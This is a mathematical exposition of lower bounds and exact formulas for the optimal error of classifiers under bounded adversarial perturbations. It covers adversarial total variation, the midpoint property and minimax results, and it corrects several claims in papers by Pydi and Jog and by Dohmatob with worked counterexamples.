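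To construct the classifier, we match the class 0 point at 0.5 with the class 1 point at 1 and start the search from the unmatched class 0 point at 0. That point can meet the class 1 point at 1, so the search collects its partner at 0.5 and ends. The attacker can reach everything between −0.5 and 1 from the class 0 points at 0 and 0.5, so the classifier answers "0" on that interval and "1" elsewhere. It gets the class 0 point at 3 and the class 1 point at 1 wrong, which is one third of each class.

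As Bhagoji and colleagues note, the finite case is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem on the size of a maximum matching. For infinite spaces, they replace the re-pairing step with the fact that an optimal coupling is concentrated on a set of pairs for which no re-pairing of finitely many points lowers the total cost. They then build U and V by the same alternating search. They do not check that the resulting sets are measurable, but the slightly larger family of measurable sets from the first section contains them.

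*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the equivalence between adversarial error and transport to prove a central limit theorem for a smoothed version of the error measured on a random sample.

### Attacks limited by distance

If the attacker can move each point by up to ε, N(x) is the closed ball of radius ε around x. Two such balls can overlap only if their centres are at most 2ε apart, by the triangle inequality. In an ordinary vector space the converse also holds, because the point halfway between the centres lies in both balls. The common-neighbour cost is then 1 exactly when d(x, y) > 2ε, and the theorem becomes

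optimal adversarial error = (1 − TV_{2ε}(P, Q))/2.

Pydi and Jog prove this formula directly in their 2019 paper, where they acknowledge the similar result by Bhagoji and colleagues. Pydi and Jog write TV_{2ε} as D_ε.

Their proof works with sets. Suppose the classifier answers "1" in a region A. It loses the class 0 points in the expansion A ⊕ ε. To describe the class 1 points that survive, define the shrunken set A ⊖ ε as all points whose entire ε-ball lies in A. A class 1 point is safe exactly when it lies in A ⊖ ε, so the adversarial error is

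½ P(A ⊕ ε) + ½ (1 − Q(A ⊖ ε)) = ½ (1 − [Q(A ⊖ ε) − P(A ⊕ ε)]).

Strassen's theorem at tolerance 2ε, with the two distributions exchanged, gives

TV_{2ε}(P, Q) = supremum over closed sets S of [Q(S) − P(S ⊕ 2ε)].

The bracketed expression in the error formula uses a shrunken set and an expanded set, while the expression in Strassen's theorem uses a set and a larger expansion of it. The proof shows that the two expressions have the same supremum.

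No classifier can make its bracket larger than TV_{2ε}. Given A, let S = A ⊖ ε. Expanding S by ε gives a set inside A, because the ε-ball around each point of S lies in A. Expanding a second time gives a set inside A ⊕ ε. If two expansions by ε amount to one expansion by 2ε, then S ⊕ 2ε lies inside A ⊕ ε, and

Q(A ⊖ ε) − P(A ⊕ ε) ≤ Q(S) − P(S ⊕ 2ε) ≤ TV_{2ε}(P, Q).

To construct a classifier that comes as close as we like to this limit, take a set S from Strassen's theorem whose difference is close to TV_{2ε}, and let A = S ⊕ ε. The classifier answers "1" at every position within ε of S. All class 1 points in S are safe, since their ε-balls lie in A. The class 0 points it loses are within ε of A and therefore within 2ε of S. Hence

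Q(A ⊖ ε) − P(A ⊕ ε) ≥ Q(S) − P(S ⊕ 2ε).

For the two overlapping intervals and a budget of 0.1, one optimal set is S = [1.2, 1.8]. It contains 0.6 of class 1, and its expansion by 0.2 starts at 1, where class 0 ends, so TV_{0.2} = 0.6. The resulting classifier assigns class 1 to points between 1.1 and 1.9. The adversary can make it misclassify 0.4 of class 1 and none of class 0, so its error is 0.2. Any classifier with a single threshold between 0.7 and 1.1 has the same error.

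Pydi and Jog consider only closed decision regions A, while Bhagoji and colleagues allow all measurable ones. Both obtain the same optimal error, so allowing regions that aren't closed gives the classifier no advantage.

The 2019 paper by Pydi and Jog states the theorem for separable Hilbert spaces, which may have infinitely many dimensions. But the proof uses the compactness of closed balls, which holds only in finite dimensions, to show that the expansion of a closed set is closed. In infinite dimensions this can fail. For example, if e₁, e₂, … are perpendicular unit vectors, the points (ε + 1/n)eₙ form a closed set. Its expansion by ε contains the points eₙ/n, which approach the origin, but it doesn't contain the origin, which is more than ε from every point of the set.

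The theorem still holds if we choose S to be compact. Some compact subset of S contains almost all the class 1 probability in S, and replacing S with this subset cannot increase P(S ⊕ 2ε). Expansions of compact sets are closed. The other half of the proof, that no classifier does better, follows from the pair argument.

### The factor of two

The tolerance equals the attack budget when only one class can move, and the sum of the two budgets when both can, because each point covers part of the distance. In an ordinary vector space, an attacker who can move class 0 by 0.15 and class 1 by 0.05 therefore forces the same error as one who can move both by 0.1 or a single class by 0.2.

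The table shows the optimal error for the two overlapping intervals, where TV_r = 0.8 − r up to r = 0.8.

| Budget ε | TV_{2ε} | Optimal error, one class moving | Optimal error, both classes moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

An attacker needs a budget of 0.8 to reduce the classifier to random guessing if they can move only one class, but 0.4 if they can move both.

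When the tolerance is 2ε, the Wasserstein bound from the previous section becomes ½ (1 − (W_p/(2ε))^p). The two overlapping intervals are identical except for a shift of 0.8, so W_p = 0.8 for every p. The bound is therefore zero or negative at every budget up to 0.4, although the true error rises from 0.1 to 0.5 over that range.

Pydi and Jog also solve the problem for any two uniform distributions on intervals. Let class 0 be uniform on the shorter interval I and class 1 on the longer one. Then TV_{2ε} = 1 − Q(I ⊕ 2ε), and the best classifier assigns class 0 on I ⊕ ε and class 1 elsewhere. Their theorem gives the optimal error as Q(I ⊕ 2ε), but the correct value is ½ Q(I ⊕ 2ε), which follows from the transport cost derived in their proof.

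For example, let class 0 be uniform on [0, 1], class 1 be uniform on [−1, 3], and the budget be 0.25. The best classifier outputs "0" between −0.25 and 1.25. All class 0 points are safe, but the attacker can push every class 1 point between −0.5 and 1.5 into the "0" region. These points make up half of class 1, so the adversarial error is 0.25.

A coupling shows that this is optimal. It pairs each class 1 point y between −0.5 and 1.5 with the class 0 point halfway between y and 0.5. Paired points are at most 0.5 apart, and the pairs cover half of each class's probability, so TV_{0.5} is at most 0.5 and no classifier has an error below 0.25. Without an attacker, the lowest error would be 0.125.

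### The midpoint property

The formula with TV_{2ε} depends on the space having the midpoint property, which means that every two points x and y have a third point z with d(x, z) = d(z, y) = d(x, y)/2. In the proof with sets, this property justifies replacing one expansion by 2ε with two expansions by ε. Two steps of length at most ε never lead farther than 2ε, but they can reach every point within 2ε only if there is a suitable intermediate point.

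Every normed vector space has the midpoint property. Dohmatob adds complete Riemannian manifolds, which are smooth curved spaces with distance measured along the surface, and closed convex subsets of separable Banach spaces. One such subset is the set of images whose pixels can take any value from 0 to 1, because the average of two such images is also in the set.

The discrete metric, in which all distinct points are at distance 1, lacks the property. Suppose the space contains just two points, a and b, with class 0 always at a and class 1 always at b, and let ε = 1/2. The attacker cannot move any sample because the points are more than ε apart, so a classifier that answers "0" at a and "1" at b never errs.

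But 2ε = 1, and a and b are at most 1 apart, so TV_{2ε} = 0. The formula with TV_{2ε} therefore gives an optimal error of one half, when the true value is zero. The common-neighbour cost gives the correct error because the reachable sets {a} and {b} have no point in common, which makes the transport cost 1 and the error 0. In the proof with sets, expanding {b} once by 1 gives the whole space, while expanding it twice by 1/2 gives only {b}.

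The same thing happens with any two distributions on a discrete space. TV₁ is always 0, so at ε = 1/2 the formula gives an error of 1/2. But no point can move, so the true optimal error is the ordinary (1 − TV)/2, which is 0.35 for the three-outcome example with TV = 0.3.

The theorem in Pydi and Jog's 2022 paper allows unequal class frequencies and is stated for every complete separable metric space. It does not assume the midpoint property, and without that property it is false. The two-point space, which is complete and separable, is a counterexample when the classes are equally likely. The gap is in a lemma whose proof treats an expansion by 2ε as two expansions by ε. The paper defines the midpoint property only later, when it analyses the contest between attacker and classifier, and gives the discrete metric as an example of a space without it. The results there for general metric spaces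 assume the property, so the counterexample does not affect them.

The midpoint property is sufficient but stronger than necessary. At a budget of ε, the formula requires only that any two points within 2ε of each other have some point within ε of both. Bit strings, with distance measured by the number of differing positions, satisfy this whenever ε is a whole number. For example, at a budget of 2, the attacker can make two strings that differ in four bits identical by flipping two bits in each. At a budget of 1.5, the attacker can flip only one bit per string, so strings that differ in three bits cannot be made identical, although they count as matched in TV₃.

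Rounding can cause a similar problem with images. Suppose pixel values must be whole numbers and two images differ by one level in each of four pixels, so their Euclidean distance is 2. With a budget of 1, the attacker can change only one pixel by one level in each image, so the images still differ in at least two pixels. Rounding matters less when pixel values differ by many levels, because it then shifts the halfway image only slightly compared with the distance between the two originals.

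Without the midpoint property, the formula can only err in one direction. The construction of a classifier from S uses nothing but the triangle inequality, so it works in every metric space and shows that the optimal error is at most (1 − TV_{2ε})/2. The error is also at least as high as when the attacker can move only one class. Therefore, in every complete separable metric space,

(1 − TV_ε)/2 ≤ optimal adversarial error ≤ (1 − TV_{2ε})/2.

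Anyone who uses the formula to show that robust classification is impossible should therefore check that points from the two classes can be moved to the same place. If the points cannot, the formula may overstate the unavoidable error, as it does in the two-point space.

### Restricted classifiers

The exact formula describes the best of all measurable classifiers. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that the formula gives only a lower bound for a smaller class, such as linear classifiers or neural networks of a fixed design. The pair argument still applies to every classifier in the smaller class, but the classifier that reaches the bound may not be in that class.

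With class 0 uniform on [0, 1], class 1 uniform on [−1, 3] and a budget of 0.25, the optimal error is 0.25, but achieving it takes two boundaries. The best single-threshold classifier answers "1" above 1.25. It classifies every class 0 point correctly however the point moves, but any class 1 point below 1.5 can be misclassified. Those points make up 0.625 of class 1, so the error is 0.3125. The extra 0.0625 comes from the restriction to one threshold, so better training could not remove it.

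For some distributions, using only a restricted class of classifiers does not increase the lowest achievable adversarial error. A single threshold is optimal for the two overlapping intervals, and Bhagoji and colleagues show that linear classifiers are optimal for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. To prove this for a particular class of classifiers, it is enough to find one member whose adversarial error equals the lower bound from some coupling.

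## Arbitrary attack rules

Some kinds of tampering are not naturally described by a distance. A vandal with black tape can cover letters on a road sign but cannot restore letters that have worn off. *Universal Lower-Bounds on Classification Error under Adversarial Attacks and Random Corruption* (Dohmatob, 2020) defines adversarial total variation for any list of permitted moves, with a limit on distance as a special case. It is a version of the paper that introduced the name "adversarial total-variation".

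### The definition

An attack rule is a closed set Ω of pairs (x, x′). The attacker may replace x with x′ if the pair belongs to Ω. A pair costs 0 inside Ω and 1 outside, and adversarial total variation is the lowest average cost:

TV_Ω(P, Q) = minimum over all couplings of Pr((X, Y) is not in Ω).

In any complete separable metric space, some coupling attains the minimum because Ω is closed. If Ω consists of all pairs of points at most r apart, TV_Ω is TV_r. If it contains only the pairs (x, x), the attacker can do nothing and TV_Ω is ordinary total variation.

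Dohmatob gives pixel erasure as an example of an attack that no distance can express, citing *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017). But the attack in that paper changes one pixel of an image instead of erasing it. The number of pixels in which two images differ is a distance, so this attack has a budget of 1 in that distance. It could push 68% of CIFAR-10 test images and 16% of ImageNet test images into at least one wrong class.

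Under a true erasure rule, the attacker may turn up to k pixels black but cannot make a black pixel bright again, so Ω may contain (x, x′) without containing (x′, x). A distance cannot describe such a rule because it is the same in both directions.

In a simple example, images have two pixels, each bright (1) or black (0), and the attacker can erase one pixel. Class 0 is always (1, 1) and class 1 is always (1, 0). The attacker can turn the class 0 image into the class 1 image but not the reverse, so TV_Ω(P, Q) = 0 and TV_Ω(Q, P) = 1. TV_Ω is therefore not symmetric for one-way rules, although Dohmatob calls it a distance between distributions. The triangle inequality is guaranteed only if any two permitted moves in a row amount to a single permitted move. This condition holds when the attacker can erase any number of pixels, but not when the limit is k pixels.

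Strassen's theorem carries over to attack rules:

TV_Ω(P, Q) = supremum over closed sets A of [P(A) − Q(Ω(A))],

where Ω(A) is the set of all positions that the attacker can reach from A. Dohmatob's version of the formula uses the points from which the attacker can reach A. This makes no difference for symmetric rules, but it gives the wrong answer for erasure. If A contains only the image (1, 1), no other image can reach A, so his formula gives a value of 1 although TV_Ω(P, Q) = 0. The set Ω(A) also contains (1, 0), which brings the difference down to 0.

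### Rules that force a move

Dohmatob's main bound for attack rules is

optimal adversarial error ≥ (1 − TV_Ω(P, Q))/2.

Here P and Q must each have total probability 1. Dohmatob gives each class distribution a total mass of 1/2. With that scaling, the right-hand side would never fall below 1/4, even for classes that a classifier can separate perfectly.

The bound follows from the pair argument of the previous section. If (x, y) belongs to Ω, the attacker can move the class 0 point x to the class 1 point y. If the attacker can also leave y where it is, the classifier misclassifies one of the two points.

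Dohmatob states the result for every attack rule, but the argument requires that the attacker be allowed to leave y where it is. Suppose the attacker must move each point on a line exactly 1 to the left or right. Every class 0 point starts at 0 and every class 1 point starts at 1. The pair (0, 1) belongs to Ω, so TV_Ω = 0 and the bound gives an error of at least 1/2. But the attacker can only move class 0 points to −1 or 1 and class 1 points to 0 or 2. A classifier that assigns −1 and 1 to class 0, and 0 and 2 to class 1, has zero error.

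This rule is symmetric, so assuming symmetry alone would not make the bound true. An appendix to the paper assumes that Ω is symmetric and contains every pair (x, x), but the statement of the bound includes neither condition. Pydi and Jog complain in their 2022 paper that theoretical work often leaves the attacker's possible strategies unclear, and that such carelessness has led to incorrect proofs and insufficient assumptions.

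An earlier version of the argument did not have this problem. *Limits on Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Dohmatob, 2019), a set of slides for a talk in October 2019, gives each point x a set of reachable positions and lets Ω contain the pairs whose sets overlap. This is the common-neighbour cost of Bhagoji and colleagues, and it gives a valid bound whether or not the attacker can leave points unmoved. In the 2020 paper, Ω is instead the set of moves the attacker can make. The paper says that choosing Ω to be the pairs with overlapping sets recovers the setting of Bhagoji and colleagues, but under its definition this choice lets the attacker move x all the way to x′, when originally he could only move both points to a shared position. If the original budget was ε on a line, the new attacker has a budget of 2ε.

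Dohmatob presents his bound as an extension of the result by Bhagoji and colleagues. If the attacker may leave any point unchanged, every pair in Ω has a common neighbour, so their bound is at least as strong as his, and it can be much stronger. For example, suppose an attacker can erase one of three pixels, class 0 is always (1, 1, 0) and class 1 is always (0, 1, 1). The attacker can't turn either image into the other, so TV_Ω = 1 and Dohmatob's bound is 0. But the attacker can turn both images into (0, 1, 0), so the true error is 1/2.

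Dohmatob also warns against confusing the optimal adversarial error with the adversarial error of the classifier that is best without an attack. The two errors differ in the previous section's example, where class 0 is uniform on [0, 1] and class 1 is uniform on [−1, 3]. Without an attack, the best classifier answers "0" exactly on [0, 1]. An attacker with a budget of 0.25 can make it misclassify half of class 0 and three eighths of class 1, an error of about 0.44. The best classifier under the same attack has an error of 0.25.

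### The missing factor of two

For attacks limited by distance, Dohmatob's bound becomes (1 − TV_ε)/2, where the tolerance ε equals the attacker's budget. This lower bound can be well below the true error. If class 0 is always at 0 and class 1 is always at 2ε, the points are more than ε apart, so TV_ε = 1 and the bound is 0. But the attacker can move both points to ε, so every classifier has an adversarial error of at least 1/2.

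Dohmatob remarks that his bound is exact in complete separable metric spaces with the midpoint property. The real line is such a space, so this example refutes the remark. His expression is the exact error for an attacker who can move only one class. In his theorem about moved distributions, each class can move by at most ε/2, which is the two-sided attack that TV_ε describes.

The bound is still valid, but wherever the midpoint property holds, replacing ε with 2ε strengthens it. The bounds below therefore use a tolerance of 2ε.

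### One shift for every sample

Calculating TV_{2ε} exactly may be hard in high dimensions, but a simple attack gives an upper bound on it, and so a lower bound on the error. In a normed vector space, the attack adds a fixed vector z of length at most ε to every class 0 point and subtracts it from every class 1 point. This shifts the distributions P and Q to P + z and Q − z.

Now couple the shifted points X + z and Y − z so that they are equal as often as possible. When they are equal, X and Y differ by 2z, so they are at most 2ε apart. Hence TV_{2ε}(P, Q) ≤ TV(P + z, Q − z). This holds for every permitted z, so

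optimal adversarial error ≥ ½ (1 − infimum over ‖z‖ ≤ ε of TV(P + z, Q − z)).

Dohmatob prints a supremum in place of the infimum. The printed inequality is true but useless because z = 0 is a permitted shift, so the supremum is at least TV(P, Q) and the bound never exceeds the lowest error without an attacker. The derivation in his appendix gives an infimum, as do his 2019 slides and the proof by Bhagoji and colleagues for Gaussian classes. Dohmatob's paper also limits z to length ε/2, another result of the missing factor of two.

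Dohmatob calls the best z a "doubly universal" perturbation because the same vector works on all samples and against all classifiers. The attacker only needs to know each sample's class to decide whether to add or subtract z.

For the overlapping intervals and a budget of 0.1, shifting class 0 right and class 1 left by 0.1 gives [0.1, 1.1] and [0.7, 1.7]. These overlap by 0.4, so the bound is 0.2, which equals the true error. The bound is well below the true error when the best attack must move points of the same class in different directions. With class 0 uniform on [0, 1], class 1 uniform on [−1, 3] and a budget of 0.25, every permitted shift leaves the short interval inside the long one. The total variation stays at 0.75, so the bound is 0.125, the same as without an attack. The true error is 0.25, because the attacker can pull class 1 points in from both sides.

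In his 2019 slides, Dohmatob uses the translation bound to show how little a classifier can learn from a few samples. Each coordinate of an unknown vector μ comes from a standard normal distribution. Class 1 samples are Gaussian around μ and class 0 samples around −μ, with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The learner computes the best estimate μ̂ of μ from n labelled samples. As far as the learner can tell, new samples are centred at μ̂ and −μ̂. If every coordinate of μ̂ is at most ε in absolute value, an attacker can shift both centres to the origin, and the classifier can only guess.

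With few samples this is very likely, because the best estimate stays close to zero when the data are noisy. Dohmatob concludes that if

n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 ln d),

the average adversarial error is at least ½ (1 − 1/d), whatever the learning method. For d = 3,072, σ = 20 and ε = 1, this applies to any learner with six samples or fewer. Someone who knew μ could reach an error of about 0.14, because the attack cancels only the coordinates of μ between −1 and 1 and reduces the others by 1.

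### Bounds from the spread of each class

Two further bounds need even less information. They use only how far each class spreads around a central point.

Suppose that a class 0 point lies more than t from a centre m₀ with probability at most α(t), and that the same holds for class 1 around a centre m₁. Let Δ be the distance between the centres. By the triangle inequality,

d(X, Y) ≤ d(X, m₀) + Δ + d(Y, m₁).

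If X and Y are more than 2ε apart, at least one of them must be more than ε − Δ/2 from its centre. The probability of this is at most 2α(ε − Δ/2), so

optimal adversarial error ≥ ½ − α(ε − Δ/2), for ε ≥ Δ/2.

Dohmatob has α((ε − Δ)/2) instead, which requires twice the budget for the same result. The argument works for every coupling, so pairing nearby points does not improve the bound. This makes the bound easy to calculate but often weak.

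The moment bound replaces the tail probability with an average. Let M be an increasing convex function with M(0) = 0, choose a reference point x₀, and let α now be a number such that

E[M(d(X, x₀))] + E[M(d(Y, x₀))] ≤ 2α.

If X and Y are more than 2ε apart, their average distance from x₀ is more than ε. Since M is increasing and convex, the average of M(d(X, x₀)) and M(d(Y, x₀)) is then more than M(ε). By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most α/M(ε), so

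optimal adversarial error ≥ ½ (1 − α/M(ε)).

Dohmatob prints this bound, but his proof contains two mistakes. He uses a tolerance of ε, and he infers from d(X, Y) > ε that the average distance from x₀ exceeds ε, when it is only guaranteed to exceed ε/2. The two factors of two cancel if the space has the midpoint property, but without that property the bound can be false. For example, in the previous section's two-point space, the true error is 0 at a budget of 0.9, but with M(r) = r and x₀ at one of the points, α is 1/2 and the formula gives about 0.22.

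If M grows faster, the bound approaches 1/2 faster, but α may be very large. For classes with Gaussian-like tails, Dohmatob suggests M(r) = exp(r²/σ²) − 1, for which the gap to 1/2 shrinks roughly as exp(−ε²/σ²).

If M(r) = r^p, the moment bound is never better than the Wasserstein bound ½ (1 − (W_p/(2ε))^p), which Pydi and Jog derive. Convexity gives W_p^p ≤ 2^p α, and substituting this into the Wasserstein bound gives the moment bound. The moment bound is simpler to use because it needs no coupling. Dohmatob tries to derive the Wasserstein bound by setting α = W_p^p in his moment theorem. That step is invalid because two identical classes have W_p = 0 but usually lie at a positive distance from x₀. The Wasserstein bound is still correct, since it follows directly from Markov's inequality, as shown earlier.

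For the two overlapping intervals, the best reference point is 0.9, the middle of the overlap. Points in each class are on average 0.41 from it, so with M(r) = r the moment bound is ½ (1 − 0.41/ε). This is positive only when ε is above 0.41, but the true error already reaches 1/2 at ε = 0.4.

### Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions

A CIFAR-10 colour image has 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 32 × 32 pixels. Suppose each class is Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, with independent coordinates of standard deviation σ = 0.1. The attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε, so we measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate (the ℓ∞ distance). The class means are 0.5 apart by this measure.

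The translation bound reaches 1/2 at ε = 0.25 because the attacker can then make the two distributions identical by moving each mean halfway towards the other. This moves each coordinate by at most 0.25, however many coordinates the means differ in.

For the tail bound, Dohmatob estimates the probability that any of m Gaussian coordinates deviates by more than t as at most 2m exp(−t²/(2σ²)). Using this as α(t) gives

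optimal adversarial error ≥ ½ − 2m exp(−(ε − Δ/2)²/(2σ²)).

With m = 3,072 and Δ = 0.5, the right-hand side is negative until ε is about 0.68 and reaches 0.4 near ε = 0.72. With Dohmatob's tolerance of ε, the exponent is −(ε − Δ)²/(8σ²) and the bound doesn't reach 0.4 until ε = 1.44. His printed formula has m instead of 2m, 4 instead of 8, and a plus sign in the exponent, which would make the bound fall without limit as ε grows.

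The table assumes that the means differ in only one coordinate. The Wasserstein bound uses W₂ = 0.5, since the classes are identical apart from the shift.

| Budget ε | Translation bound | Wasserstein bound, p = 2 | Tail bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | none | none |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

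The tail bound becomes stronger than the Wasserstein bound for p = 2 only at budgets far above 0.25, which already reduces every classifier to guessing. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 could turn every image into the same uniform grey. Even using the exact probability that some coordinate deviates by more than t only lowers the budget needed for an error of 0.4 from 0.72 to about 0.66.

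The tail bound gets weaker as the dimension grows, because more coordinates mean more chances of a large deviation. With a single coordinate and the same σ and Δ, it reaches 0.4 at a budget of about 0.49. Dohmatob nevertheless describes the bound as an example of the concentration of measure in high dimensions, in which some high-dimensional distributions put nearly all their probability close to any set of moderate size.

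## Attacks on whole distributions and the order of play

The translation attack in the previous section moves every sample of a class by the same vector. An attacker who can move each sample differently can turn the class distributions P and Q into any pair P′ and Q′ within W∞ distance ε of them. The best classifier for the altered data has an error of (1 − TV(P′, Q′))/2, so the attacker wants P′ and Q′ to be as close as possible. Call the smallest total variation the attacker can reach the post-attack distance:

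post-attack distance = infimum of TV(P′, Q′) over all P′ and Q′ with W∞(P, P′) ≤ ε and W∞(Q, Q′) ≤ ε.

In ordinary vector spaces this equals TV_{2ε}(P, Q), so an attacker who must choose the attack before seeing the classifier can do as much damage as one who sees the classifier first.

### Meeting at the midpoint

The post-attack distance is never below TV_{2ε}. Take any permitted P′ and Q′, and chain three couplings together as in the one-sided proof. This gives X from P, X′ from P′, Y′ from Q′ and Y from Q, where X is within ε of X′, Y is within ε of Y′, and X′ differs from Y′ with probability TV(P′, Q′). Whenever X′ = Y′, the triangle inequality puts X and Y within 2ε of each other. Hence

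TV_{2ε}(P, Q) ≤ Pr(d(X, Y) > 2ε) ≤ Pr(X′ ≠ Y′) = TV(P′, Q′).

For the other direction, let (X, Y) be a coupling that attains TV_{2ε}. The attacker moves X and Y to their midpoint if they are at most 2ε apart, and otherwise leaves both where they are. No point moves farther than ε, and the resulting points differ only when X and Y were more than 2ε apart. The total variation after the attack is therefore at most TV_{2ε}, and the attacker can reach the infimum.

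Dohmatob gives this construction, as do Pydi and Jog. Two points can have several midpoints (opposite points on a sphere have a circle of them), so the construction needs a rule for choosing one. The rule must be measurable for the moved points to have a distribution. Dohmatob notes that a classical selection theorem provides such a rule in every complete separable metric space with the midpoint property. Without that property, the post-attack distance can exceed TV_{2ε}. In the two-point space with ε = 1/2, nothing can move, so the post-attack distance is 1 although TV₁ = 0.

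For the intervals [0, 1] and [0.8, 1.8] with a budget of 0.1, moving each matched pair to its midpoint puts class 0 on [0, 0.6] and [0.7, 1.1], and class 1 on [0.7, 1.1] and [1.2, 1.8]. The two classes then share 0.4 of their probability, so the total variation is 0.6, which equals TV_{0.2}.

### Fixed moves and random moves

Papers on adversarial error describe the attacker in several ways. Some restrict the attacker to a map, which must send all samples of a class at the same position to the same place. Others are less restrictive and let the attacker choose the destination at random, or pick any distribution P′ in the W∞ ball of radius ε around the original distribution P. These last two are equivalent, since a plan that turns P into P′ without moving anything farther than ε also specifies how to randomise.

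The restriction to maps does not weaken the attacker if the classifier is already fixed. Suppose the classifier answers "1" in a region A. A map can send every class 0 point within ε of A to some point of A, giving A probability P(A ⊕ ε). Random moves cannot give A more, because every sample that ends up in A started within ε of it. The same argument applies to class 1. Pydi and Jog prove that the three descriptions give the same adversarial error for every Borel region A.

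When the attacker must commit first, maps can be weaker than randomised attacks. Let class 0 always be at 0, let class 1 be at −1 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and let ε = 1/2. An attacker who can randomise sends half of class 0 to −1/2 and half to 1/2, and moves the class 1 points at −1 and 1 to the same two places. The classes become identical, so every classifier has an error of 1/2. A map has to send all of class 0 to one place. At most half of class 1 can reach it, because the points at −1 and 1 have no destination in common. The total variation is therefore at least 1/2, and the best classifier's error is at most 1/4.

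If the classifier must commit first in this example, the attacker can force an error of 1/2 using only maps. If the classifier answers "1" at any point from −1/2 to 1/2, the attacker can move all of class 0 there. If it answers "0" throughout that interval, the attacker can get all of class 1 misclassified by moving −1 to −1/2 and 1 to 1/2. So with maps, the error rises from 1/4 to 1/2 when the classifier commits first instead of the attacker. The attacker can remove this gap by tossing a coin to choose between two maps, one sending class 0 to −1/2 and the other sending it to 1/2, provided the classifier does not learn the result.

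Dohmatob shows that maps do as well as random moves when both classes have densities. Suppose the points in the example are spread out, so that class 0 is uniform on [−0.1, 0.1] and class 1 is uniform on the union of [−1, −0.9] and [0.9, 1]. A map can now move the two halves of class 0 in opposite directions, the left half 0.45 to the left and the right half 0.45 to the right. If each half of class 1 also moves 0.45 towards the centre, the classes become identical without any randomness.

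A map that sends each point to a single place can do worse than random moves, even when no single position has positive probability. In the plane, let class 0 be uniform on the vertical segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1), and let class 1 be spread evenly over the two parallel segments one unit to the left and right. With ε = 1/2, points from the two classes can meet only if they are at the same height, and only halfway between their segments. At each height, a map can send the class 0 point to only one side, where only half of class 1 can join it, so the total variation cannot fall below 1/2. Random moves reduce it to 0 by sending each class 0 point left or right with equal probability, while class 1 moves inward to meet it.

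### Who moves first

Write the error of region A on attacked distributions P′ and Q′ as

½ P′(A) + ½ (1 − Q′(A)).

The classifier is chosen to minimize this number, and the attack to maximize it. If the classifier is fixed first, the attacker responds with the worst permitted pair, and the lowest achievable error is the optimal adversarial error. If the attacker commits first, the classifier can be the best region for P′ and Q′, and the attacker can force an error of half of one minus the post-attack distance. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so this error cannot exceed the optimal adversarial error.

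The two values are equal, a result known as the minimax theorem. With equally likely classes and the midpoint property, it follows from the results above, because both values are (1 − TV_{2ε})/2. Pydi and Jog also prove it for unequal class frequencies. An attacker who knows the two class distributions therefore gains nothing from seeing the classifier, and a defender who knows the distribution of the attacked samples does no better than one who chooses the best robust classifier in advance.

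The equality can hold without the midpoint property. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*, prove a minimax theorem that instead requires every bounded sequence of points to have a convergent subsequence. Every finite space meets this condition. In the two-point space with ε = 1/2, the error is 0 in either order of play.

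A Nash equilibrium is a region A\* and a pair of attacked distributions (P\*, Q\*) such that neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, gives two conditions that together characterise such an equilibrium:

- The attack does as much damage to A\* as any permitted attack could.
- A\* picks the more likely class at almost every position of the attacked samples.

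The intervals at a budget of 0.1 provide an example. Let A\* be everything above 0.9, and let the attack be the midpoint attack described earlier. A fifth of the attacked class 0 lies above 0.9 and a fifth of the attacked class 1 lies below it, so the error is 0.2. This is the highest error any attack can force on this threshold. It is also the lowest error any region can have on the attacked data, since the total variation between the two attacked classes is 0.6.

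Pydi and Jog call this a pure equilibrium, meaning that neither player randomises between strategies. The word "pure" is slightly misleading for the attacker, whose single strategy may include random moves. In the example with class 0 at 0, the attacker needs random moves to reach equilibrium.

The formula for the post-attack distance doesn't support Dohmatob's conclusion from it that practitioners should do ordinary training on attacked data instead of adversarial training, which recomputes the attack as the classifier changes. On the attacked intervals, both classes are equally dense between 0.7 and 1.1, so a classifier can predict either class at any point there and still have the minimum error of 0.2 on those data. If its predictions alternate in very narrow stripes, an attacker who responds to the stripes can make it misclassify nearly every class 0 point above 0.6 and nearly every class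 1 point below 1.2, so its adversarial error is close to 0.4. Ordinary training on the worst-case data could produce either this classifier or the threshold at 0.9.

The worst-case attack need not be unique either. Shifting class 0 right by 0.1 and class 1 left by 0.1 also leaves a total variation of 0.6, but produces different attacked distributions. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* proves that the optimal attack is unique when the classes have densities and the cost of moving a sample meets certain conditions. A hard limit on distance cannot meet those conditions, because the intervals have densities but the optimal attack on them is not unique.

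### When an optimal classifier exists

The minimax theorem compares an infimum with a supremum, which doesn't guarantee that any classifier reaches the optimal error. Pydi and Jog prove that one does in finite-dimensional vector spaces. Their proof uses an inequality for expansions:

P((A ∪ B) ⊕ ε) + P((A ∩ B) ⊕ ε) ≤ P(A ⊕ ε) + P(B ⊕ ε).

This holds because expanding a union gives the union of the expansions, while expanding an intersection gives a set inside both expansions. Set functions with this property are called 2-alternating capacities, and Huber and Strassen developed a theory of robust statistical tests for them in 1973. That theory provides an optimal region and a worst-case pair of distributions.

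Pydi and Jog guarantee less in general complete separable spaces with the midpoint property. Their theorem guarantees a worst-case pair when the classes are equally likely, but not when their frequencies differ, and it doesn't guarantee an optimal region in either case. Both players can still come as close to equilibrium as they like.

García Trillos and colleagues prove that some optimal classifier answers "1" on a Borel region whenever bounded sequences have convergent subsequences. They first find an optimal randomised classifier, which answers "1" at position x with some probability f(x). They then make it deterministic by fixing a threshold t between 0 and 1 and having the classifier answer "1" wherever f(x) is at least t. This region is optimal for almost every t.

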